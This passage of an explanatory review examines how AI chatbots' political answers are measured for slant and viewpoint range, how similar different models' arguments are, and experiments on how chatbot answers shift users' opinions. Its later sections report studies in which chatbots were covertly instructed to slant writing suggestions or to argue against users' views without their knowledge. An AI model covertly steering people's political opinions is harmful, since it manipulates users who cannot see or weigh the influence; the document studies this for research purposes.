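A model can have a wide window and still lean strongly to one side. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest window, but with no assigned role it scored −5.1 on both axes, well into the left-wing and socially liberal quarter. DeepSeek R1 started near the centre and had a window of only 1.3 percent. Gemini would probably have written a right-wing essay on request, but it would have given a left-wing answer if asked for its view without a named perspective.

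A window therefore doesn't measure how many viewpoints appear in one answer. Source A could recommend leaving the tax rate alone by default but argue for a sharp cut or a sharp rise whenever a user requested it. Its window would be wide, but a user who made no request would see only one position. Conversely, if a model responds to every role with an essay that sets out all sides, the rater marks the essays as neutral, the points gather in the middle, and the model appears narrow. DeepSeek R1 had one of the smallest windows but came second on the political questions in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, though the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

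The windows are also rough estimates. A weak model may fail to play a role because it lacks the ability, and this is hard to tell apart from a refusal. Each point summarizes 62 essays, so the chart can't show which statements a model refused to argue for. It could have argued a right-wing authoritarian's position on taxes but refused to on race. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi also did not assess the quality of the arguments, so a model that wrote three weak sentences for a flat tax would get as much credit as one that argued for it well.

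## Whether different AI models give the same arguments

A user who suspects that an answer has left something out can ask again or try another company's chatbot, but this helps only if the second answer contains something new. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that eight models together represented many more viewpoints than one did, though their study measured whether people felt represented, not whether the arguments differed. Researchers who compared the content of thousands of answers found that the leading models' answers overlap considerably.

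### Similar answers to the same request

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations, such as one for a metaphor about time, and had each model answer every request 50 times. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then scored how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 as the maximum.

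When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format. They had a model sort the answers by core idea, then measured the similarity between answers with different ideas. The median was about 0.70, and 20 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8 (32 percent with another way of sorting). Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is some real convergence, but a high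 score doesn't prove that two answers express the same idea.

Sorting answers by idea is more informative. Of 750 new answers about time from 15 models, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that people have made this comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team had a usable set of human answers for comparison. To show that models offer less variety than people, researchers have to ask both the same question and count the ideas in their answers.

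### Five models and 195 debates

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this for public debates in *Argument Collapse*. They collected 1,039 essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* feature Room for Debate, in which several invited writers each answered the same question in about 350 words. They added 448 longer replies from 61 forums in *Boston Review*, a political and literary magazine. They left out debates whose answers depend on fast-changing events, because the models were writing years after most of the human writers.

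Five models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Minimax M2.7) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions under three sets of instructions. The basic instructions consisted of only the question.

A smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, reduced each essay to one main argument and a list of supporting arguments. It then compared pairs of arguments from the same debate and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels counted as a match. On 100 test pairs, two of the researchers agreed 90 percent of the time about whether there was a match, and Gemini agreed with each of them 93 percent of the time.

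An argument is unique if no other argument in its group matches it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated what share of arguments would be unique in random samples of the same size *m*, which for main arguments was at most five. If a group has *n* arguments and argument *i* has *d*ᵢ matches, then

unique rate = (1/n) Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

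where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction inside the sum is the chance that a sample containing argument *i* contains none of its matches. Suppose seven of nine writers each make an argument of their own and the other two make the same one. In samples of five, the seven are always unique. Each of the other two is unique with probability C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or one half. The unique rate is (7 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 9, or 89 percent.

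| | People | Models, basic instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models gave the same argument, that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility, a goal that comes from social anxiety and marketing. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same. Of the others, one wanted more and better hand washing, one argued that ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, and one argued that religious purification is mainly a search for the sacred.

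The result doesn't seem to depend on whether the models saw the older debates in training. Three of the models finished training before some or all of the six most recent *Boston Review* forums appeared. In those six forums, 84.0 percent of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 percent of the models'.

The 62-point gap in the *New York Times* debates probably overstates the usual difference in variety between people and models. Editors have little use for five essays that make the same argument, so the writers they invite are likely to differ more than five people who are simply asked the same question. The comparison also reduced the models' variety by using only one representative argument from each, although each model wrote as many essays per debate as there were human writers. Someone who asks five chatbots once each will sometimes get a less typical answer. Still,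 these two effects would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

People can hold the same political position for different reasons, so a unique argument doesn't necessarily represent a distinct position. The models argued for both sides of yes-or-no questions, so they mainly lack variety in their arguments for each side.

### The reasons behind the same conclusion

To compare supporting arguments, Kim and colleagues looked at 16 *New York Times* debates in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. The models still gave the same reasons as one another far more often than the people did. The share of unique supporting arguments depends on how a match is defined, and it rises to 94.9 percent for people and 60.6 percent for models if only equivalent arguments count.

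People named a particular case or measure more often than models, which tended to cite general principles and unnamed research. One person cited Hurricane Sandy as evidence of inadequate flood protection, and another wanted bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. A general reason can support more than one conclusion, which may be why the models also used the same arguments in opposing essays. In 26 debates, essays strongly for and strongly against a proposal shared 12.7 percent of their supporting arguments when models wrote them and 6.5 percent when people did. A reader who asks a chatbot for an essay on each side may therefore find some of the same reasons in both.

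Assigning a model a point of view made its arguments only a little more varied. When Kim and colleagues gave a model the main argument, background and tone of each human writer in turn, an average of 18.4 percent of its supporting arguments were unique, less than half the human rate.

### Asking for variety

The third set of instructions had each model write several essays at once, one for every human writer in the debate, and vary the central claims as widely as possible. The share of a model's main arguments that were unique among its own essays rose considerably, to between 45 percent (GPT) and 82 percent (Gemini). The figure for people, calculated the same way, was 62 percent.

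This variety did not guarantee that a model found the arguments people had made. Gemini recovered 55 percent of the distinct human main arguments, only slightly more than Claude, which recovered the fewest at 50 percent. Together, the five models recovered 73.9 percent. They found 98.1 percent of the arguments that several people made, but only 67.8 percent of those that one person made. In the cleanliness debate, four of the five models now argued for better hand washing, but only one mentioned cultural differences and only one mentioned religious purification.

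Recovering half of these arguments may be a respectable result for the number of essays the models wrote. Kim and colleagues did not measure how many another panel of writers would have recovered, and it might have been fewer. In samples of up to five human writers, only about 35 percent of main arguments had a match among the others, though this isn't a fair benchmark because the editors chose the writers.

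Depending on the model, 40 to 52 percent of the models' new arguments matched nothing that a *New York Times* writer had argued. One example is the claim that obsessive sterilization keeps people apart and prevents real human connection. These arguments would lower the models' scores on Wu and Bodhwani's measure of validity, but the average debate had only about five writers, so some of the arguments could still be common among the public.

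Users can also draw out more opinions by asking follow-up questions. Yao compared single answers with short interviews that used neutral follow-ups, such as asking what other thoughts the model had on the topic. All seven models gave more varied opinions in the interviews. Group discussions among simulated people produced a partly different set of opinions. After allowing for chance, about half of the kinds of opinion in the interviews were missing from the discussions, and vice versa. Yao had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether people hold the extra opinions.

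### Measured against an equal number of people

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared models with a human benchmark, but for creative writing rather than politics. They divided a collection of human responses into two equal groups and tested how much of the first group the second covered. Then they repeated the test, replacing the second group with the same number of responses from a model.

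A human response counts as covered if at least one response from the other group lies close enough to it when both are embeddings. If *H* is the set of human responses, *d* is the distance from a human response *h* to the nearest model response, and ε is the cut-off, then

coverage = (number of h in H with d ≤ ε) / |H|

In one example, four people suggest uses for a rope: "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Its suggestions cover the first three human responses but not the belt, so its coverage is 3/4. The cut-off for a match came from the typical spacing between human responses.

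Yang and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized open-weight models on three tasks. Average coverage was 0.35 for uses of a rope, 0.39 for lists of unrelated words and 0.47 for short Harry Potter stories. An equal number of people covered about 0.89 on each task. Making the models' word choices more random raised their coverage, but it stayed well below the human figure. When the models' responses were pooled, each added model raised coverage by less than the one before, and the combined responses still covered less than the smaller set of human responses. The models mostly missed unusual responses, those with few others similar to them.

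This is the clearest evidence that the shortfall doesn't come just from comparing a few answers with a large and varied public. It doesn't directly apply to how the leading models answer political questions, because those models are much more capable than the ones tested here. Closeness is also a loose standard for longer texts. When human and AI judges checked matched pairs, they judged the rope uses clearly similar 77 percent of the time, but the events in the Harry Potter stories only 32 percent.

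### Chatbots and web search

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared asking several chatbots with searching the web on 155 topics, including free speech, nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each topic, broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that had the same meaning. They used the first 40 pages that Google returned for each topic as the baseline.

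They measured variety with Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use for counting species. If *p* is each claim's share of all the claims, then

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The result is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. In the tax example, Source A scores 1 and Source C scores 5. Source B, which follows public support, scores about 4.4 because the rarer positions add less to the score.

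Every model scored lower than the search results. The best model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, while search averaged 3,110, about 19 percent higher. Wright and colleagues consider this difference a minimum because their adjustment for sample size favoured the models. Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. Access to web pages also made models' claims considerably more varied. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more of their training text and so return to the same material.

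The scores are an imperfect comparison of what readers get from chatbots and from search, because hardly anyone reads 40 web pages on a topic or a chatbot's answers to 200 requests. The measure also counts false claims as much as true ones. Models should all give the same date for the fall of the Berlin Wall, but a search that turned up three different dates would score higher. Low diversity is a better warning sign on topics like free speech, where people disagree about values, but the overall averages combine these topics with factual ones.

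Variety also depends on where the claims come from. For topics tied to a particular country, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English version significantly more in five of eight countries, and there was no significant difference in the other three. All the requests were in English, so a user who writes in another language might get a different mix.

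### What disappears in post-training

Overall scores don't show which ideas go missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) examined which climate change solutions go missing by comparing models before and after post-training. The researchers asked each model for the best or most promising solution, typically in one sentence. They used 64 versions of the request and collected 50 answers to each version from every model. The models included base and post-trained versions from eight open-weight families. An AI model picked out the solutions in each answer, and the researchers sorted them into 48 topics.

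Renewable energy gained the most. Its odds of appearing were about 45 times as high in large post-trained models as in small base models, though part of the increase comes from the larger models' size. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they can grow much more than the frequency does. If a small base model mentioned renewables in 10 percent of its answers, its odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying by 45 gives odds of 5 to 1, or 83 percent of answers, which is about eight times as often.

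Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power all became less common after post-training. Four newer low-cost commercial models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, brought up nuclear power again and promoted carbon pricing, but almost never mentioned alternative economic systems. Having these models brainstorm first restored a little of the variety. A model specialized in climate questions kept more of it.

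When Peter and colleagues repeated the test on poverty and homelessness, universal basic income and retraining gained, while reform of pensions and landlords' practices lost. Basic income and landlord reform both appeal mainly to the left, so a left-right score could miss the rise in one and the fall in the other.

The wording of the request probably exaggerates the narrowing. It is reasonable for a model asked to name the best solution in one sentence to give the one with the most expert support, and renewable energy is a sensible choice. The model might discuss land use or economic reform if it had a page. A base model's answers aren't a standard of good coverage, since they reflect whatever people happened to publish. Peter and colleagues accept that some losses are desirable, because post-training also removes toxic and inaccurate material. They also accept that someone has to decide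 which topics are valuable.

### Do the evaluators prefer common arguments?

One possible cause is the automated evaluators that developers use in place of human preferences. Some are reward models, which learn from people's ratings to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers can then train a chatbot to get high scores from them. Kim and colleagues gave six evaluators essays from 102 debates, where some essays made an argument that others shared and some made a unique one. All six evaluators favoured the shared arguments, in 59 to 75 percent of debates, though one evaluator's preference among human-written essays could have been due to chance.

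Most of the evaluators also preferred the models' writing. When a person and a model made the same main argument, five of the six evaluators chose the model's essay in at least 89 percent of debates. The sixth, a reward model for creative writing, chose it about half the time.

Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to test how well such evaluators reflect human disagreement. The evaluators' scores followed the average human rating less closely where people disagreed or where answers were similar in quality. Some of that drop is expected, because correlations tend to weaken when the items compared cover a narrower range. Still, if people like two answers equally and a reward model consistently scores one higher, training on its scores will favour that answer for no good reason.

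These findings do not prove that evaluators caused the models to converge. Proving it would require training otherwise identical models with different evaluators and counting their arguments. Common arguments may also score well because they are better. If several writers independently reach the same argument, that is some evidence in its favour, and an argument may be rare because it is weak. One of the six evaluators, an AI judge that scored essays on 15 aspects of argument quality, also favoured shared arguments. Kim and colleagues measured variety rather than quality and do not suggest that the human essays were better.

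But an argument can matter in politics even if it isn't strong. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, one writer argued that people should be sceptical when technology companies lobby for more H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. The writer's reason was that the programme often displaces Americans. None of the five models made that argument, even when the instructions asked for variety. Economists disagree about how much displacement there is, but someone who had never heard the argument would find it hard to follow the American dispute over these visas.

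## Answers that pass one test and fail another

When two audits of a chatbot reach different results, as those by the *Washington Post* and the Swedish researchers did for OpenAI's, the cause may be a difference in the model, language or type of request. Scoring the same answers in two ways rules out those explanations, and a few studies contain enough data to do this.

### Many viewpoints or many people

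Poole-Dayan and colleagues report what share of viewpoints each answer in their benchmark covered and what share of participants held those viewpoints. The two figures are far apart on some political questions.

| Question | Models | Viewpoints covered | Participants who held them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay conversion therapy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 | 2 of 13 | 82% |
| Russia as an ally | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemma 3 | 4 of 8 | 7% |
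| Russia as an ally | Llama 3.3, Llama 4 | 4 of 8 | 86% |
| Transgender rights | GPT-4.1, o4-mini, DeepSeek V3 | 1 of 3 | 17% |
| Transgender rights | Llama 3.3 | 1 of 3 | 81% |
| Mass deportations | Gemma 3 | 6 of 11 | 60% |
| Mass deportations | GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, o4-mini | 4 of 11 | 77% |

On conversion therapy, the published shares fit a sample of 61 people, with 49 in one viewpoint group and each of the other 12 in a group of their own. Claude's answer satisfied the group of 49 and one other person, so it covered 50 of the 61 people but only 2 of the 13 viewpoints.

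The Russia question split people in much the same way, with about 48 of 59 in one group. This time Claude's answer did not satisfy the large group, but it satisfied four people who each counted as a separate viewpoint. Llama 4's answer satisfied the large group and three people who each counted as a separate viewpoint. Both answers have a coverage of 0.50, although Claude's represents four people and Llama 4's represents about 51.

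The conversion therapy result shows that an answer can do very well when judged by how many people it satisfies and still leave out 11 viewpoints. Judging by range can also miss a serious omission. On Russia, Claude covered half the viewpoints, above the models' average of 39%, but left out the one that four fifths of the participants held.

The Russia result is stronger evidence of a failure than the conversion therapy result. The 11 viewpoints missing on conversion therapy each belonged to one person and could be minor variations. The group missing on Russia had 48 members, so that explanation doesn't apply. But the 7 percent figure may exaggerate the failure, because the benchmark counts all 48 as unrepresented even if their average rating falls just short of 4.

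The question about transgender rights gives better evidence because it depends less on groups with only one person. The shares are consistent with three groups of 47, 10 and 1 people. Llama 3.3 covered only the group of 47, three models including GPT-4.1 covered only the group of 10, and the other four covered no group. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 therefore have the same coverage on this question, but their weighted coverage differs by 64 points.

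The choice of score also changes the overall ranking. DeepSeek R1 ranked second of the eight models on coverage but seventh on weighted coverage, whether the scores included all 60 questions or only the political ones. It often represented small groups and missed the largest one.

Weighted coverage measures popularity, which is not the same as matching public opinion. In the tax example, Source A's weighted coverage was 0.40. Source B matches the public perfectly over many answers, but its weighted coverage averages 0.26 (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1²) if people feel represented only by an answer that gives their own position. So training a model to satisfy as many people as possible with each short answer would move it away from the distribution of public opinion and toward the single most common view.

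### Slant and coverage

The benchmark shares 15 questions and seven models with Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's slant study, so Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare how slanted people found the models with how many viewpoints the models covered. Poole-Dayan recalls that the team was alarmed when the slant study came out, because they feared the work had already been done, and that they then had to work out how slant and range differ.

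Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that people tended to see the models with higher coverage as more slanted. The correlation between neutrality and coverage was −0.41, where −1 would mean coverage falls in a perfect straight line as neutrality rises. They describe this as a potential trade-off. *Coordinates of Capability* goes further and cites the correlation as proof that covering several viewpoints is more than producing safe, centrist answers.

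Seven models are too few to show much about how neutrality and coverage are related. If neutrality and coverage were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up by chance about 36 percent of the time. The correlation would need to reach about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test. The researchers also report a rank correlation (Kendall's τ of −0.24), which compares the models two at a time. Among the 21 pairs, the more slanted model had higher coverage in 13 and lower coverage in 8.

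The result also depends heavily on one model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It had the highest coverage of the seven, at 0.36, and ranked as the second most slanted in the slant study. The other six had coverage between 0.23 and 0.31, and among them there is practically no correlation (about +0.08).

The data show that neutrality and coverage are different. If they were nearly the same, their correlation would be close to +1, which is outside even a generous margin of error (about −0.89 to +0.50). But the data don't establish the stronger claim that there is a trade-off, meaning that a developer who improves one score should expect to lose some of the other.

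Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that an answer with several perspectives may look more biased next to a bland one. That is possible, but o4-mini's answers on two questions point to another explanation. On carbon emissions, o4-mini and Llama 4 each represented only one of four viewpoints. o4-mini represented the people who wanted more regulation, about 80 percent of the sample, while Llama 4 represented a group of about 5 percent who wanted to balance regulation against the economy. On gun control, most of the people o4-mini satisfied wanted stricter laws.

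In these cases, o4-mini seems to have gained coverage by giving a large camp an answer it liked. A slanted answer might therefore raise the score without presenting more views. This can't be the whole explanation, since o4-mini also covered 12 of 17 viewpoints on defunding the police and 6 of 9 on the death penalty. To settle this, researchers would need to count the viewpoints in each answer and compare that count with the answer's perceived slant.

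### Less lean, no more range

Meta tried to make Llama 4 less slanted than Llama 3.3, so comparing them is a rough test of whether reducing slant widens the range of viewpoints a model covers. According to Meta's own figures, reported by the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz, Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often and refused to respond on 2 percent of debated topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3.

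Llama 4 scored lower than Llama 3.3 on coverage of viewpoints on the political questions (0.26 against 0.29) and on weighted coverage (0.32 against 0.40). Llama 3.3 also scored slightly higher on the questions about values and everyday life. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say this calls into question how far efforts to address political bias widen the range of viewpoints a model covers.

Llama 4 covered more viewpoints than Llama 3.3 on four of the 15 political questions, fewer on four, and tied on seven. Neither model's coverage differed from the average by more than chance would explain. These results don't show that the work on bias made Llama 4 narrower, and because the two models also differ in size and design, even a clear gap could have had another cause. Halving the strong lean seems to have brought no measurable gain in range, which is what we would expect if Meta had aimed for two-sided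 balance and achieved it.

### Even sides, missing arguments

Kim and colleagues compared AI and human essays on both balance and range. For the 97 *New York Times* debates with a yes-or-no question, an AI model labelled each essay as supporting the proposition, opposing it or staying neutral.

| | People | Models, basic instructions | Models, asked for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays supporting the proposition | 49.7% | 56.1% | 49.6% |
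| Essays taking a strong stance, for or against | 76.1% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

Asking the models for variety brought the share of supporting essays almost exactly into line with the human share. But each model's essays still covered only 50 to 55 percent of the distinct main arguments that the human writers had made, and strong stances were still rarer than among people. An audit that checked only the share of supporting essays would miss both gaps.

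The recovery figures cover all 195 debates, not just the 97 with two sides. The five models' combined essays included 79 percent of the human arguments on yes-or-no questions and 70 percent on open-ended ones. So even in the debates where the sides were balanced, about a fifth of the arguments were missing. A single model presumably missed considerably more.

The close match of 49.6 and 49.7 percent is less impressive than it looks. When one of the researchers labelled 20 essays by hand, the AI labels agreed on only 14, so a difference of a tenth of a point is too small to be meaningful. An average can also come from one-sided texts that cancel each other out, as in the Swedish study. The human figure also depends on which writers the *New York Times* invited, so matching it doesn't establish a match with the public.

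A single essay can also be balanced but narrow. One debate was about what is lost and what is gained from Silicon Valley's influence on Washington. With the basic instructions, all five models gave the same gain and the same loss: they credited technology experts with modernizing government services and warned that the industry's influence threatens democratic accountability. The balance is unsurprising because the question covered both gains and losses, so the uniformity is more informative.

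One human writer argued that Silicon Valley's lack of demographic diversity leaves it with blind spots about the people government serves. Another argued that technology companies' influence is much like that of other innovative industries and that the government should build up its own expertise. No model made either argument, even when asked for variety. In response to that request, all five added an essay calling the arrival of technology workers in government a necessary corrective, which no human writer had argued.

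### One answer or many

A change to a model can also look like a loss by one measure and a gain by another. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, by Thom Lake, Eunsol Choi and Greg Durrett, re-examined the finding that post-training makes a model's answers less diverse. They found that much of the apparent loss of diversity came from removing irrelevant and unhelpful material and from combining information. The post-trained model tended to put into one longer answer the points that a base model might spread across several.

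In the tax example, this is a move from Source B toward Source C. An auditor who counted the differences among many answers would report a loss of variety, but a user who read only one answer would see more positions than before. This benefit to the user requires a long answer, and Peter and colleagues' format allowed only one sentence.

A model's balance also depends on the type of task. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested models in three roles on questions without a consensus. The models were balanced when writing answers and could argue opposing sides when debating, but as judges they took definite positions, for example favouring vegetarianism for its effects on health and the environment. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections, they tended to default to "no".

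The paper compares the judging role to distributional pluralism. That seems too generous, since a model that keeps returning the same verdict is closer to Source A than to Source B. But the contrast between the roles is a reason for auditors to be cautious about using AI graders, because a model that writes balanced answers may not judge other models' answers evenly.

### What each score rewards

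The meaning of a score in Anthropic's paired test depends partly on which model grades the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* examines cases where Claude and GPT-5, as graders, disagreed about whether a model had treated two requests equally. It suggests that Claude put more emphasis than GPT-5 did on whether the two answers were comparable in substance and presentation.

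Every measure in the table below would give a good score to some answer that most readers would find unhelpful.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | A poor answer that would score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with opinion polls | Positions that appear more or less often than in the public | Reasons, and how little one reader sees | One position per reader, picked at random by popularity |
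| Perceived slant | A lean that people can notice | Views that belong to neither party | A vague, centrist answer that explains no position |
| Paired even-handedness | Better treatment of one side's requests | Arguments missing from both answers | Two equally narrow, one-sided essays |
| Share of essays on each side | A tendency to support or oppose proposals | Variety within each side | Essays split evenly for and against, with one argument repeated on each side |
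| Coverage | Viewpoints whose holders don't feel represented | How many people hold each view, and whether it is accurate | A long list that gives popular errors the same standing as sound views |
| Weighted coverage | Failure to represent large groups | Small groups | A one-sided case for a view that 80 percent of people hold |

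## Experiments on how AI answers change people's opinions

These measures describe what a chatbot writes. Slanted or narrow answers do most harm if they change what people think. They could move average opinion toward one side or shrink the differences between people's opinions.

Most experiments compare averages, which can miss a loss of variety. In the tax example, opinions have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. If a chatbot moved everyone a quarter of a step toward higher taxes, the average would rise to 3.25 and the standard deviation would stay the same (ignoring people already at the top of the scale). If it moved everyone a fifth of the way toward position 3, the average would stay at 3 but the standard deviation would fall to about 0.9. A researcher who compared only averages would detect the first change but miss the second. A chatbot could also keep people from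 learning that other positions exist without changing anyone's opinion, and a researcher could not detect that from either the average or the standard deviation.

### Writing suggestions that favour one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest got suggested continuations from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and a hidden instruction slanted the suggestions toward either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad.

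People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of people who had used the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35 percent of unaided writers. Measured across the full response scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

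Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and posts by people who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned toward the assistant's side. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, more than half thought its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, made the assistants strongly one-sided, and surveyed people in the same session. The two assistants pushed in opposite directions, so average opinion hardly moved overall, and people probably ended up slightly further apart. If a whole country used one slanted assistant, average opinion would probably shift. If liberals and conservatives each chose an assistant that suited them, the gap between them might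 grow.

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a larger study in *Science Advances*, with two experiments that Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education, some of them with AI suggestions that favoured testing. On a five-point scale, the opinions of those who got suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the pro-testing position than the opinions of those who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing shifted opinions less.

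The other experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked for people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved. People again moved toward the assistant's position, while the control group did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards did not reduce the effect. The researchers measured only short-term changes, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

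The preprint of this study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, describes people's attitudes as converging toward the AI's position. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, went further in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, warning that AI can homogenize our thoughts. The published results don't show homogenization, because a group's average can move toward the AI's position while its members still differ from one another as much as before.

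### Conversations about candidates and policies

Those assistants had instructions to take a side. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested models without such instructions. The researchers recruited 935 registered American voters in early 2024, when Joe Biden was still expected to be the Democratic candidate. Of these, 695 had a five-exchange conversation with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about Biden's and Donald Trump's policies. Voters divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the experiment.

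Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points, roughly as if 2 percent of voters had switched from Trump to Biden. Nearly 20 percent of Trump's supporters became less supportive of him, and 24 percent of neutral voters moved toward Biden. Biden's own supporters did not change significantly, perhaps because many could hardly become more supportive.

This pattern could also make people's opinions more alike. Suppose three voters give Biden 0, 50 and 100 points, and a chatbot persuades the first two to give him 10 points more. The average rises from 50 to about 57, and the standard deviation falls from about 41 to 37. Potter and colleagues could use their scores to check for both effects, but their main result concerns only the change in the average.

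Stray argues that the shift toward Biden is not by itself evidence of bias. The shift may be legitimate or even desirable if people heard good arguments and changed their minds, but it would be unacceptable if the chatbot had left out key information or perspectives. The size of a shift therefore cannot show whether an answer was faulty unless someone also reads the conversations and looks for what was missing.

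Stray also mentions that Potter and colleagues' models were told to include their "own subjective thoughts". That may explain why *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reached a different result. In its experiment, people became 3.5 percentage points more likely, on average, to side with the model's position. But when the model only gave information, without instructions to argue a side, it had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Potter and colleagues' models may therefore have persuaded people because they volunteered opinions, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules now discourage.

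Potter and colleagues describe another experiment, Fisher and colleagues' *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), which used one far-left and one far-right chatbot. People made political decisions on unfamiliar topics, and their decisions moved toward the side of the chatbot they had used. This design is good at detecting a shift, but people were probably at their most persuadable because they had little prior opinion to defend. It also can't show whether an ordinary chatbot makes people's views more alike, because these two chatbots moved their users in opposite directions.

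### Open persuasion and everyday use

The largest effects come from experiments in which a model openly tries to change someone's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated their agreement with statements about British politics before and after a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 percentage points (41 percent) more than a written message from the same model, which implies about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

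*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, mainly because they could supply more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If these differences carry over to ordinary use, a slant in one company's chatbot could change opinions more than the same slant in another's.

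But people seldom ask a chatbot to talk them out of their views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
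- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents toward each other. Its small effect is therefore better evidence about whether differences shrink than about whether the public drifts to one side. If opinions followed a bell curve split at the middle, the averages of the two camps would start about 1.6 standard deviations apart. If both camps then moved by 0.034 standard deviations, the gap would shrink by 0.068, or about 4 percent.

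The experiment covered one policy, which many users may rarely have mentioned, so the chatbot's arguments could have been strong but infrequent. The practical result is the same for ordinary users, at least on subjects they seldom discuss. Someone who talks about politics with a chatbot every day might change their opinions more. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

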